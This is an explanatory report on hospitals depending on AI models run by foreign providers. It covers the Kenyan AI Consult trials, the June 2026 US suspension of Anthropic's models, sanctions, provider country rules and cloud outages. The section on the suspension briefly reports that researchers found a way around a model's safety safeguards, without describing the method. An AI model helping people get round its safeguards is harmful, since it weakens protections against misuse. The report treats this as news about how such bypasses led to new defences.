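# Clinical AI that depends on foreign-controlled inference infrastructure

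## How hospitals come to rely on AI models run from abroad

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank emergency patients by urgency, check clinicians' diagnoses and write up consultations. Much of the newer software for these tasks relies on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A few companies, mostly American, own the strongest models, and a clinic that uses one usually has no copy of it. Instead, the clinic's software sends a description of the patient over the internet to a computer elsewhere, which returns an answer in a few seconds.

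Using an AI model run from abroad is cheap. In a Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the model at about four US cents per patient. Using such a model also gives a foreign company, and whatever government that company answers to, control over part of the consultation. An AI service is foreign-controlled when it is subject to the decisions of a company or government outside the hospital's country, wherever the servers are.

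The Kenyan case is unusually well documented. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its checking tool, AI Consult, ran on a model from the American company OpenAI in both studies described below.

### The path of a query

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a further supervised year. The officer types into EasyClinic, a commercial record system that runs in the cloud. Whenever the officer moves out of an important field (the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines), EasyClinic collects the record so far, without the patient's name and other identifiers. It adds a long prompt containing instructions, context about Penda, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good responses, then sends everything to OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

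The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer can ignore, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report more than 8,000 calls to the model a day, with an average wait of under three seconds.

Patient notes travel to the model, and its answer returns, through an API (application programming interface). Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. Blüthgen (2025), in *Technische Grundlagen großer Sprachmodelle*, explains the steps for radiologists. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for every token that might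 come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learns nothing from the patient during inference. But the notes, in a form that the software can process, and the whole model must be on the same machine, so a clinic without specialised hardware sends its notes to the model.

EasyClinic is the integrator here, the company that builds a clinical product on someone else's model. OpenAI is the provider, which develops the model and offers it as a service. The host is the cloud company whose machines run the model, and it may be the provider itself. Agweyu and colleagues list the parts of AI Consult as the record system, the prompt and the model. They leave out the host, which is easy to forget because a clinic may never deal with it directly.

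| Who | Can stop the query | Can change the answer | Can read the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or clinic | Yes, by switching the feature off | Yes, through its settings and often the prompt | Yes |
| Integrator | Yes, by a configuration change or by going out of business | Yes, through the prompt, the alert thresholds and the choice of model | Usually, including the patient's name |
| Host | Yes, through a breakdown or a suspended account | Rarely on purpose, though it can slow the answer down | Technically yes, while the model runs; the contract may forbid it |
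| Provider | Yes, by closing an account, blocking a country or retiring the model | Yes, with a new version or a filter on requests | Yes, whatever the integrator sends; the contract may limit storage |
| Government over the host or provider | Yes, by an order to the company | Indirectly, through rules for the company | Possibly, by a legal demand to the company |

Clinicians can also lose access to a foreign-run model through an error in their record system. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error in that system switched AI Consult on for some officers who were supposed to work without it, causing 45 protocol violations before the team corrected it. The opposite error would have taken the tool away from officers who were using it, without any involvement from OpenAI.

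A provider's ability to change the answers that software receives depends partly on the name the software uses to request the model. The software can request a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version with its own exact name, or an alias, which is a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. In *Cross-interface persistent memory for large language model-assisted radiology research workflows*, Angarita, Acosta Buitrago and Pérez (2026) describe a system from a Bogotá hospital that organises software projects, has no clinical use and handles no patient data. They requested Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, by a name that they had not pinned to a version, and they warn that anyone maintaining such a system must be ready for one model to replace another.

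Clinical research can also be vague about model versions. Agweyu and colleagues give their model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, yet they began enrolling patients on 22 April 2025. They may have meant May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Either way, readers cannot tell exactly which version handled the first patients' notes, and Agweyu and colleagues themselves caution that performance is tied to the specific model version.

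OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Other companies do publish theirs, and a hospital can download one of these open-weight models and run it on its own machines. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists Chinese hospitals that run DeepSeek-R1 this way, in sizes from 32 billion to 671 billion weights. Penda could in principle do something similar, because AI Consult is a general model plus a prompt, and another model can replace GPT-4o. Penda would presumably have to tune the alert thresholds again, which took many rounds the first time.

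### A data centre at home can still be foreign-controlled

A hospital worried about foreign control often asks where the servers are. It also needs to know who operates them, who owns the model and which country's laws apply to the owner.

Suppose a German hospital sends its notes to an American company's model in a data centre that Microsoft operates near Frankfurt. The notes never leave Germany, but Microsoft can still suspend the hospital's account, the model's owner can withdraw the model, and both companies have to obey American orders as well as German ones.

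In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed the products that American firms sell to governments worried about dependence. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU data protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret these promises as an implicit admission that customers are still exposed to American jurisdiction. It is hard to interpret them otherwise, since a company has no need to promise to challenge an order that could not apply to it.

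Some of the American firms also let a national company run their cloud, which makes the operator domestic but does not change who owns a model running there. The university hospital in Magdeburg went further and runs an open-weight model on its own premises. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes this system and lists Llama, from the American company Meta, among its keywords. Meta is a foreign company bound by foreign law, but a downloaded copy of its model runs without an API connection to Meta that anyone could cut off.

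### When the answer is missing or wrong

How much a hospital's reliance on a model run from abroad matters to patients depends on how the hospital uses the model's output, and triage is the most exposed use. For example, a hypothetical hospital outside the United States sees 150 emergency patients a day, about one every ten minutes, and runs a sepsis triage model through a US provider's API. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, so the model's score helps decide who sees a doctor first.

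If no score arrives, a nurse has to notice and assess the patient by hand, which works as long as the nurse has time and has kept up the skill. A wrong score is more dangerous than a missing one. A septic patient with a falsely low score goes to the back of the queue, and because no doctor has examined the patient yet, nobody is well placed to catch the error.

Clinicians use diagnostic support while they are with the patient. A Penda officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If the connection had been down that day, nobody would have known that an alert was missing.

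Penda's early design displayed nothing when the model had no objection, so officers waited in case a warning was still coming. Showing a green tick instead solved this and lets officers tell a clean result from a dead connection. Replies also slowed down badly when many officers used the tool at once, and advice is awkward to act on once an officer has explained the treatment to the patient, so Penda had to rework the code.

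An expert panel in the Kenyan trial reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda's clinicians, who decided whether to act on the advice, followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their choice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, so their independence offered limited protection against wrong answers.

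Note-taking tools (AI scribes) listen to a consultation and draft the record. If the scribe goes down, the clinician types, the clinic runs late and the patient comes to little harm. Errors in the draft matter more than an outage, because they stay in the record for the next clinician to act on. Blüthgen shows how a language model can produce them. It predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so a harmless opening such as "in the right lower lobe" can lead it to describe a 3.5 cm mass that is not on the scan. According to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026), the patient body Healthwatch England began its research on scribes after people complained of mistakes in their medical records.

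### What Penda's clinics would lose

Two studies measured what AI Consult adds to care, which is also a measure of what Penda's patients would lose without it.

Korom and colleagues studied visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. At each of 15 clinics, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians could see the alerts. For the other half, the model ran but its output was hidden. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. This difference does not affect the results. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

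There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physicians who rated the visits. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (a kappa statistic between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians saw only the paperwork, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes will score well whether or not care improves. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference too small to rule out chance.

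The later trial measured patient outcomes directly. The Gates Foundation funded it, though OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care or a missed diagnosis. The rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but could easily have missed a smaller effect. Reviewers of 2,000 records found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate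 treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

Losing AI Consult would therefore probably lead to worse notes and somewhat worse decisions, with no measured effect on patient outcomes over two weeks. Clinics with weaker supervision than Penda's might lose more. Some of the benefit might also last for a while after the tool is gone. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, which suggests they may have learned to avoid the common mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues worry instead that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills.

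Penda had come to depend on the tool before the trial results came out. After the first study, its lead author, Robert Korom, told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

### How many hospitals are in this position

In Britain, the use of clinical AI is growing mainly in note-taking. mHealth Spot's *Oracle's AI scribe goes live across NHS hospitals after pilot program* reports that the American company Oracle has introduced its scribe at three English hospital organisations, Barts Health, Imperial College Healthcare and Milton Keynes University Hospital. According to Think Digital Partners' *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note taking tool across NHS* (2026), staff put a phone near the patient and the hospital's own system processes the recording. Even if all of this happens in Britain, Oracle owns the product and is subject to American law.

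A hospital that buys from a British supplier may still depend on an American model, since the supplier can build its scribe on one. NHS England's register of scribe suppliers had 19 names in February, including Microsoft and the British firm Accurx (HTN, 2026). One Accurx contract covers 10,000 clinicians and 2.5 million appointments a year, according to Concordance, an unsigned industry page and so a weak source. Shand and Morris, who work on a national evaluation of these tools, write in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (2026) that robust evidence on what the tools deliver is still surprisingly limited.

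In the most detailed survey, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers collected from 2,203 US hospitals between April and October 2025 (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). They found that 81% used some form of AI. The share using generative AI, the kind that writes text, had risen from 32% to 77% in a year. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, followed by models that predict inpatients' risks, such as sepsis algorithms, at 70%.

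Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their record-system company. While 29% reported developing their own, Richwine and colleagues suspect that most of these tools are commercial models with modifications such as a custom prompt. Outside supply is therefore common, but these figures do not show foreign control, because a US hospital may use a US developer such as OpenAI, and the survey covered who developed a tool, not whose machines run it.

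Figures from elsewhere are less detailed. Three quarters of Dutch hospitals use generative AI, according to Skipr's *Onderzoek*, with an average of five AI applications of all kinds in regular use. WHO/Europe counts 32 countries in its region (64%) that use AI-assisted diagnostics, but this count doesn't show how many hospitals in each country do.

Nobody seems to have published a count of hospitals that depend on AI models under foreign control, but Dutch politicians have started to ask for similar information. In May 2026, members of the D66 party asked the responsible minister how far Dutch health care, particularly hospitals and emergency care, depends on specific cloud suppliers, and whether care providers could manage on their own in an outage (Staten-Generaal, 2026). The following month, in *Motie van de leden Bushoff en Kathmann*, Bushoff and Kathmann (2026) called on the government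 to map the concentration of the health IT market, especially among non-European companies, and to make reducing it a priority.

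## Withdrawal of service by governments and providers

The Dutch politicians who questioned their minister in May 2026 had an outage in mind. The following month, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop serving its two newest models to foreigners, and that night Anthropic switched both off worldwide. This gave hospitals abroad another reason for concern, although the case was about general AI services and did not involve any hospital. It is unusually well documented and shows who can make such a decision and how little warning customers get.

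### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic therefore put strong safeguards on Fable 5, the version for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

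Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. One official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the model's release. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was dealing with different offices.

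At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June 2026 (11:21 pm in Frankfurt and already Saturday in Nairobi), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either of two models, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he gave no details of the security concern.

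Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, the version that an ordinary business or hospital would have been using, remained unavailable. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

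He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised them only that access would return "as quickly as possible". A hospital may not know which of these routes its integrator uses.

Fable 5 also came back with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic had trained it to block the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

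Lutnick attached conditions to the return. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes Lutnick's warning that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter". The department could demand licences again if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The reported terms include no expiry date for this power and no promise of notice.

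### Whether the government had good reason

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic had provided some of the grounds for concern earlier in the year, when it warned about the hacking abilities of Mythos and held it back from wide release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first.

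Anthropic agreed that the bypass existed but thought it trivial. It tried the same tasks on less capable models, including some of its own older ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. It argued that nobody can currently make a model impossible to trick, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow bypass would stop all new releases. Anthropic did not object to the recall power itself but wanted a transparent, statutory process based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

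Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, and it ran the comparison tests itself. But it named the models it tested, so others can try them, while the government has published no evidence. Anthropic therefore has the stronger public case, though officials may know things they cannot publish.

Either way, the dispute was about the model's ability to hack, which clinics do not need. A hospital can use a model responsibly, pay its bills and keep its data in order, and still lose access because of something a stranger got the model to do.

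### Export licence letters

Export controls govern what companies may send abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, but Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can use such a letter to notify a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

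The letter goes to the provider, and hospitals have no part in the procedure. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that they need not formally approve a letter of this kind. Lutnick's letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other covers goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the worry some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using those grounds to require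 a licence for every foreign person in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A hospital sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would let BIS control remote access. Mayer Brown reasonably takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to do so.

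The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology if a competitor can copy many of the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it enough questions and training a new model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unpersuasive because, under the existing rules, a company can give a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States without that counting as an export, even though a patient engineer could use the program to reconstruct something like its source code.

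No court has decided the point. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech sued the government over the order in June. Legion had employees in Canada and had been using Fable 5. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

These legal doubts offer hospitals little protection against losing service. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. Microsoft and Amazon promise European customers that they will fight suspension orders in court, but unless a judge blocks the order within hours, customers will have no service during the case.

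Hosting the model in a Frankfurt data centre would not have kept it available, because Lutnick's order depended on who was using the model, regardless of where the servers were. The copies of Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds also went offline.

American and foreign customers lost the models for different reasons. According to *Harvard Law Review*, the regulations define a foreign person to include organisations that are not incorporated in the United States, so a hospital in Nairobi or Frankfurt was a direct target. If Anthropic could have sorted its users perfectly, American hospitals would have kept Fable 5, except for staff who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, and foreign hospitals would still have lost it. The Substack writer okhodjaev, who studies the dependence of Central Asian institutions on foreign AI, argues that a foreign bank lost access only as a side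 effect, because a bank is not a national of anywhere, but this seems to be wrong under the regulations' definition.

A provider that learns to verify nationality could obey a similar order in the future by cutting off only foreign nationals. American companies would then have much less reason to lobby and sue to restore the model.

Officials can also restrict a model without a letter. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to about twenty vetted organisations at the government's request, and broad access began on 9 July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the government now decides who gets early access to some models, though the White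 House calls participation voluntary. Such restrictions delay a hospital's access to a new model, which is a much smaller problem than losing one already in use.

A published rule would at least warn hospitals of a coming restriction. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set out the technical thresholds that concern it, so that integrators could avoid building clinical products on models likely to cross them. The previous administration published a framework in January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and model weights. It annoyed allies such as Portugal and Austria by placing them in the middle tier, and the new administration rescinded it that May. Asked in July about relying on enforcement instead of rules, Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

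### Sanctions

Governments usually impose sanctions by listing a person or organisation, and everyone under their jurisdiction must then stop dealing with them. In the United States, the president declares an emergency and the Treasury keeps most of the lists. In the European Union, the governments of the member states must agree unanimously. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but according to *Harvard Law Review*, sanctions law is a weaker basis than export controls for an order like Lutnick's, partly because it does not let the government restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

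There seems to be no documented case of a hospital losing access to an AI model because of sanctions. Two cases from office computing show how sanctions can cut a customer off from a service.

On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts. Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had received no notice and had paid for its licences in full. Microsoft restored the service about a week after suspending it.

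Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara, an Indian one, after a European decision, presumably because Microsoft does so much business in Europe that it must follow European law there. A hospital that wants to know which governments can interrupt its service therefore needs to consider where the provider and the host do business, as well as the provider's home country.

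The other case concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Donald Trump authorised sanctions against the court's officials in February 2025, and the Treasury listed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied the widespread claim that the company had cut off the court, saying it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with the sanctioned official's disconnection.

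Both sides therefore accept that one listed person lost a Microsoft account while the institution kept its service, but they have not settled who made the decision. The court seems to have disliked the exposure anyway, since the German press reported that October that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

A government is unlikely to put a general hospital on a sanctions list. Sanctions could more plausibly affect a hospital through its owner, as they did Nayara. American sanctions programmes commonly exempt medicine and medical devices, but it is unclear whether a general language model inside a record system would qualify as either. A nervous supplier might suspend the account before checking whether the exemption applies.

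### Country lists and ownership rules

Providers can also refuse customers on their own authority, through their terms of service. OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where people may use its API. Russia and Belarus are not on the list, and anyone who connects from an unlisted place risks losing their account.

For some time OpenAI did not strictly enforce its list of supported countries. In June 2024 it emailed developers in places such as China that it would block their traffic from 9 July, roughly two weeks later. Okhodjaev points out that OpenAI removed no countries from the list that summer and only enforced its existing rules. A clinic that relied on OpenAI in an unlisted country would still have lost service, but with much more warning than Anthropic's customers got in 2026.

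Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not support, such as China. Its earlier rules were based mainly on a customer's location, and Chinese companies could get around them by using subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said it was concerned that the laws of the owners' home countries could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

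A hospital could breach this rule without doing anything itself. If a Chinese insurer bought a majority of the group that owns a private hospital in Portugal, the hospital would no longer qualify for Claude, even though its staff, patients and building were unchanged. If the hospital used Claude through an integrator's product, the hospital and the integrator might both be unaware that the sale had put them in breach.

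### When a hospital's own government cuts the service

A hospital's own government can also block a foreign AI service. In March 2026, Israel's Health Ministry told all health organisations to stop using public AI tools on their networks and to move to secured ones. *Israel blocks public AI tools on government hospital computers* (Hadar, 2026) reports that the ministry's cybersecurity chief, Reuven Eliyahu, wrote to the organisations' directors that hostile actors were exploiting AI tools to attack health organisations and leak sensitive information.

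In late June, Israel's health ministry enforced its directive by blocking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on computers in government hospitals. Kikar HaShabbat's *משרד הבריאות חסם את הגישה לכלי AI בבתי החולים* (2026) reports that workers at the Sheba and Assaf Harofeh hospitals were stunned to find the tools gone, although the directive was three months old.

Doctors quickly got around Israel's block on AI tools in hospitals. In *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*, Hadar (2026) reports that one doctor said he uses AI on the laptop he takes to work, for presentations and grant applications but never for diagnosis. Shahar Shelly, who directs the neurology department at the Rambam hospital, said the block's effect on doctors who want these tools was "close to zero". He accepted that it stops attackers from entering through the hospital's network, but worried that doctors would now put patient information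 into their phones, where the hospital cannot see it.

Shelly's estimate holds for a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser. A triage score inside the record system cannot move to a doctor's phone, so a network block that covered its API would stop it from working. The Israeli block seems to have targeted public tools, and the ministry says it is working on security systems that would allow wider use of AI.

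The US government had already withdrawn an AI service from its own health department. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to drop the company, and several did so on 2 March, including the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Daily Sabah (2026). The department told staff by email that they could no longer log in to Claude. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the department's medicines regulator, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*.

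ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available to staff, and Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* suggests the ban could hamper the FDA's attempts to speed up drug reviews. Of these withdrawals, this one appears to have come closest to harming a health service. The ban affected office work at a regulator in the provider's own country, and no patient's care is known to have suffered. The dispute behind it did not concern health or any fault in the model.

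### How much of this applies to hospitals

No hospital appears to have reported losing a clinical tool in the June suspension, and no account of harm to a patient has emerged. This is to be expected, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and hospitals take longer than that to choose, test and approve a model for patient care. Penda's clinics, for example, were using GPT-4o in 2025, about a year after its launch. Fable 5 was also an awkward choice for clinical work, because Anthropic stores its customers' data for 30 days and filters some biology questions.

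A hospital whose software requested a fixed snapshot of an older Claude model would have been unaffected. Software that requested a model through an alias was more exposed, because the alias could have moved to Fable 5 after 9 June and stopped working on 12 June. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig thought the episode especially important for companies whose systems adopt the latest model automatically. Their *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises customers to check model names, aliases and routing for any path that still leads to a suspended model.

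Hospitals are arguably fairly safe from this kind of order. Officials acted because they thought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do something dangerous that other models could not. Competitors catch up, and once several companies sell models with similar abilities, blocking one company achieves little. By the time a model has completed hospital testing, its abilities are probably too common to concern US officials.

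A model's age protects it only from withdrawal motivated by fears about new abilities. The health department's ban came out of a political dispute and applied to all Claude models, including old ones. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, an ordinary service, because of who owned part of the company.

If the Commerce Department uses the power Lutnick reserved to reimpose controls on Fable 5, it will restrict a model that customers have been building into products since July. Some of those products may be medical, as Anthropic has announced that the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services will build software on Claude for clients in health care and other regulated industries. A second suspension could therefore do more damage than the one in June, which did little largely because it came so early.

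The disruption would also be hard to repair quickly. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an integrator could have switched its software to Opus 4.8 within minutes, but Greenberg Traurig warns that validation procedures or sector rules may require a review before a company makes such a switch. The review matters in a clinic because another model could rank the same patients differently, and the integrator would probably have to retune the alert thresholds.

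After the suspension, some European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The phrase is a little misleading, because the government needed Anthropic to turn the models off and could not have done the same to an open-weight model that a hospital had already downloaded. Needing Anthropic's cooperation makes little practical difference to a hospital that depends on an API, since Anthropic complied within hours.

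One event is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, and for most hospitals a suspension of this kind is still unlikely in any given year. But planners can use the event to make realistic estimates of the effects. If the hypothetical hospital had lost its sepsis model without warning on the night of Friday 12 June and got it back on 1 July, nurses would have had to assess about 2,850 patients without a score, at 150 a day.

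## Outages

A hosted model can stop working for an hour or an afternoon because something has broken, with no warning to the hospital. This happens far more often than a government order that removes a model for 19 days, which is rare.

### How a hosted model fails

According to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), infrastructure is the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the engine that runs the model, and day-to-day operations. These are all faults on the supplier's side, but a hospital can also lose service if its connection to the supplier fails.

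Both the hospital's internet line and the equipment at the other end can fail. Some organisations pay for a private link to their cloud host to avoid the public internet. On the night of 30 September 2026, a fault in Microsoft's Azure cloud left some gateways for these links unable to fetch their configuration. The incident lasted five and three-quarter hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

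The login service is easy to overlook as a point of failure because it has nothing to do with medicine. On 10 September 2026, American doctors who signed in to Microsoft's dictation and note-taking software through one login system got an authentication error and could not start work. The outage lasted 1 hour 49 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Nuance Outage History* (2026), which copies Microsoft's notices about these products.

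Overload can also cause outages. Providers usually limit how many requests an account can send per minute and return errors for requests over the limit. If an integrator serves all its clinics through one account, heavy use at one clinic can block requests from the others. A provider can also run short of machines when demand peaks, and software that immediately resends every failed request makes the shortage worse.

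Slow answers are harder to spot than missing ones, and the provider may well count them as successful requests. In the hypothetical emergency department, a nurse has to place each patient in the queue within a few minutes. If a sepsis score takes five minutes, the patient is already waiting when it appears, and somebody has to notice it and go back to the patient.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the triage tool needs five things to work at once: the hospital's internet connection, the login service, the integrator's software, the cloud host and the provider's model. If each is available 99.9% of the time, each is down for about 8.8 hours of the 8,760 in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are working at a given moment is

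0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

A tool that is available 99.5% of the time is down for roughly 44 hours a year. At 150 patients a day, about 270 patients a year would go without a score.

A single supplier can have long outages even when no chain of suppliers is involved. Microsoft 365 was up 99.526% of the time in the first quarter of 2026, which means it was down for about ten hours in three months. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) reports that this was the lowest figure in records going back to 2013.

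The links share parts, so their failures are not independent. Within one chain, this slightly reduces downtime. If all five links failed only at the same moments, the tool would be down 8.8 hours a year instead of 44.

Shared parts make backups much less effective. Suppose the hospital buys a second chain, also 99.5% available, and switches to it whenever the first one fails. If the two fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If both rely on the same login service, and that service is available 99.9% of the time, the hospital loses both for at least 8.8 hours a year, about forty times as long.

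Hospitals may not know which infrastructure they share. The University of Massachusetts Lowell is not a direct customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, but it lost services when AWS failed in October 2025 because its suppliers used AWS. UMass Lowell's *AWS Outage* (2025) lists ChatGPT and the login-checking service Duo among the affected systems.

### The cloud failures of October 2025

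The AWS failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on Sunday 19 October in the northern Virginia region. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a hidden defect in the system that automatically manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database. Software could no longer find the database, and AWS services that depend on it also failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) shows that the original database errors ended in under three hours. The knock-on failures continued for more than eleven hours after that, until 2:20 pm on Monday.

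In England, the disruption began at 7:48 on Monday morning. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) reports that at least ten NHS sites using Oracle systems were affected and that hospital trusts had to fall back on paper records. The count comes from one unnamed digital chief at a hospital trust, so it is rough.

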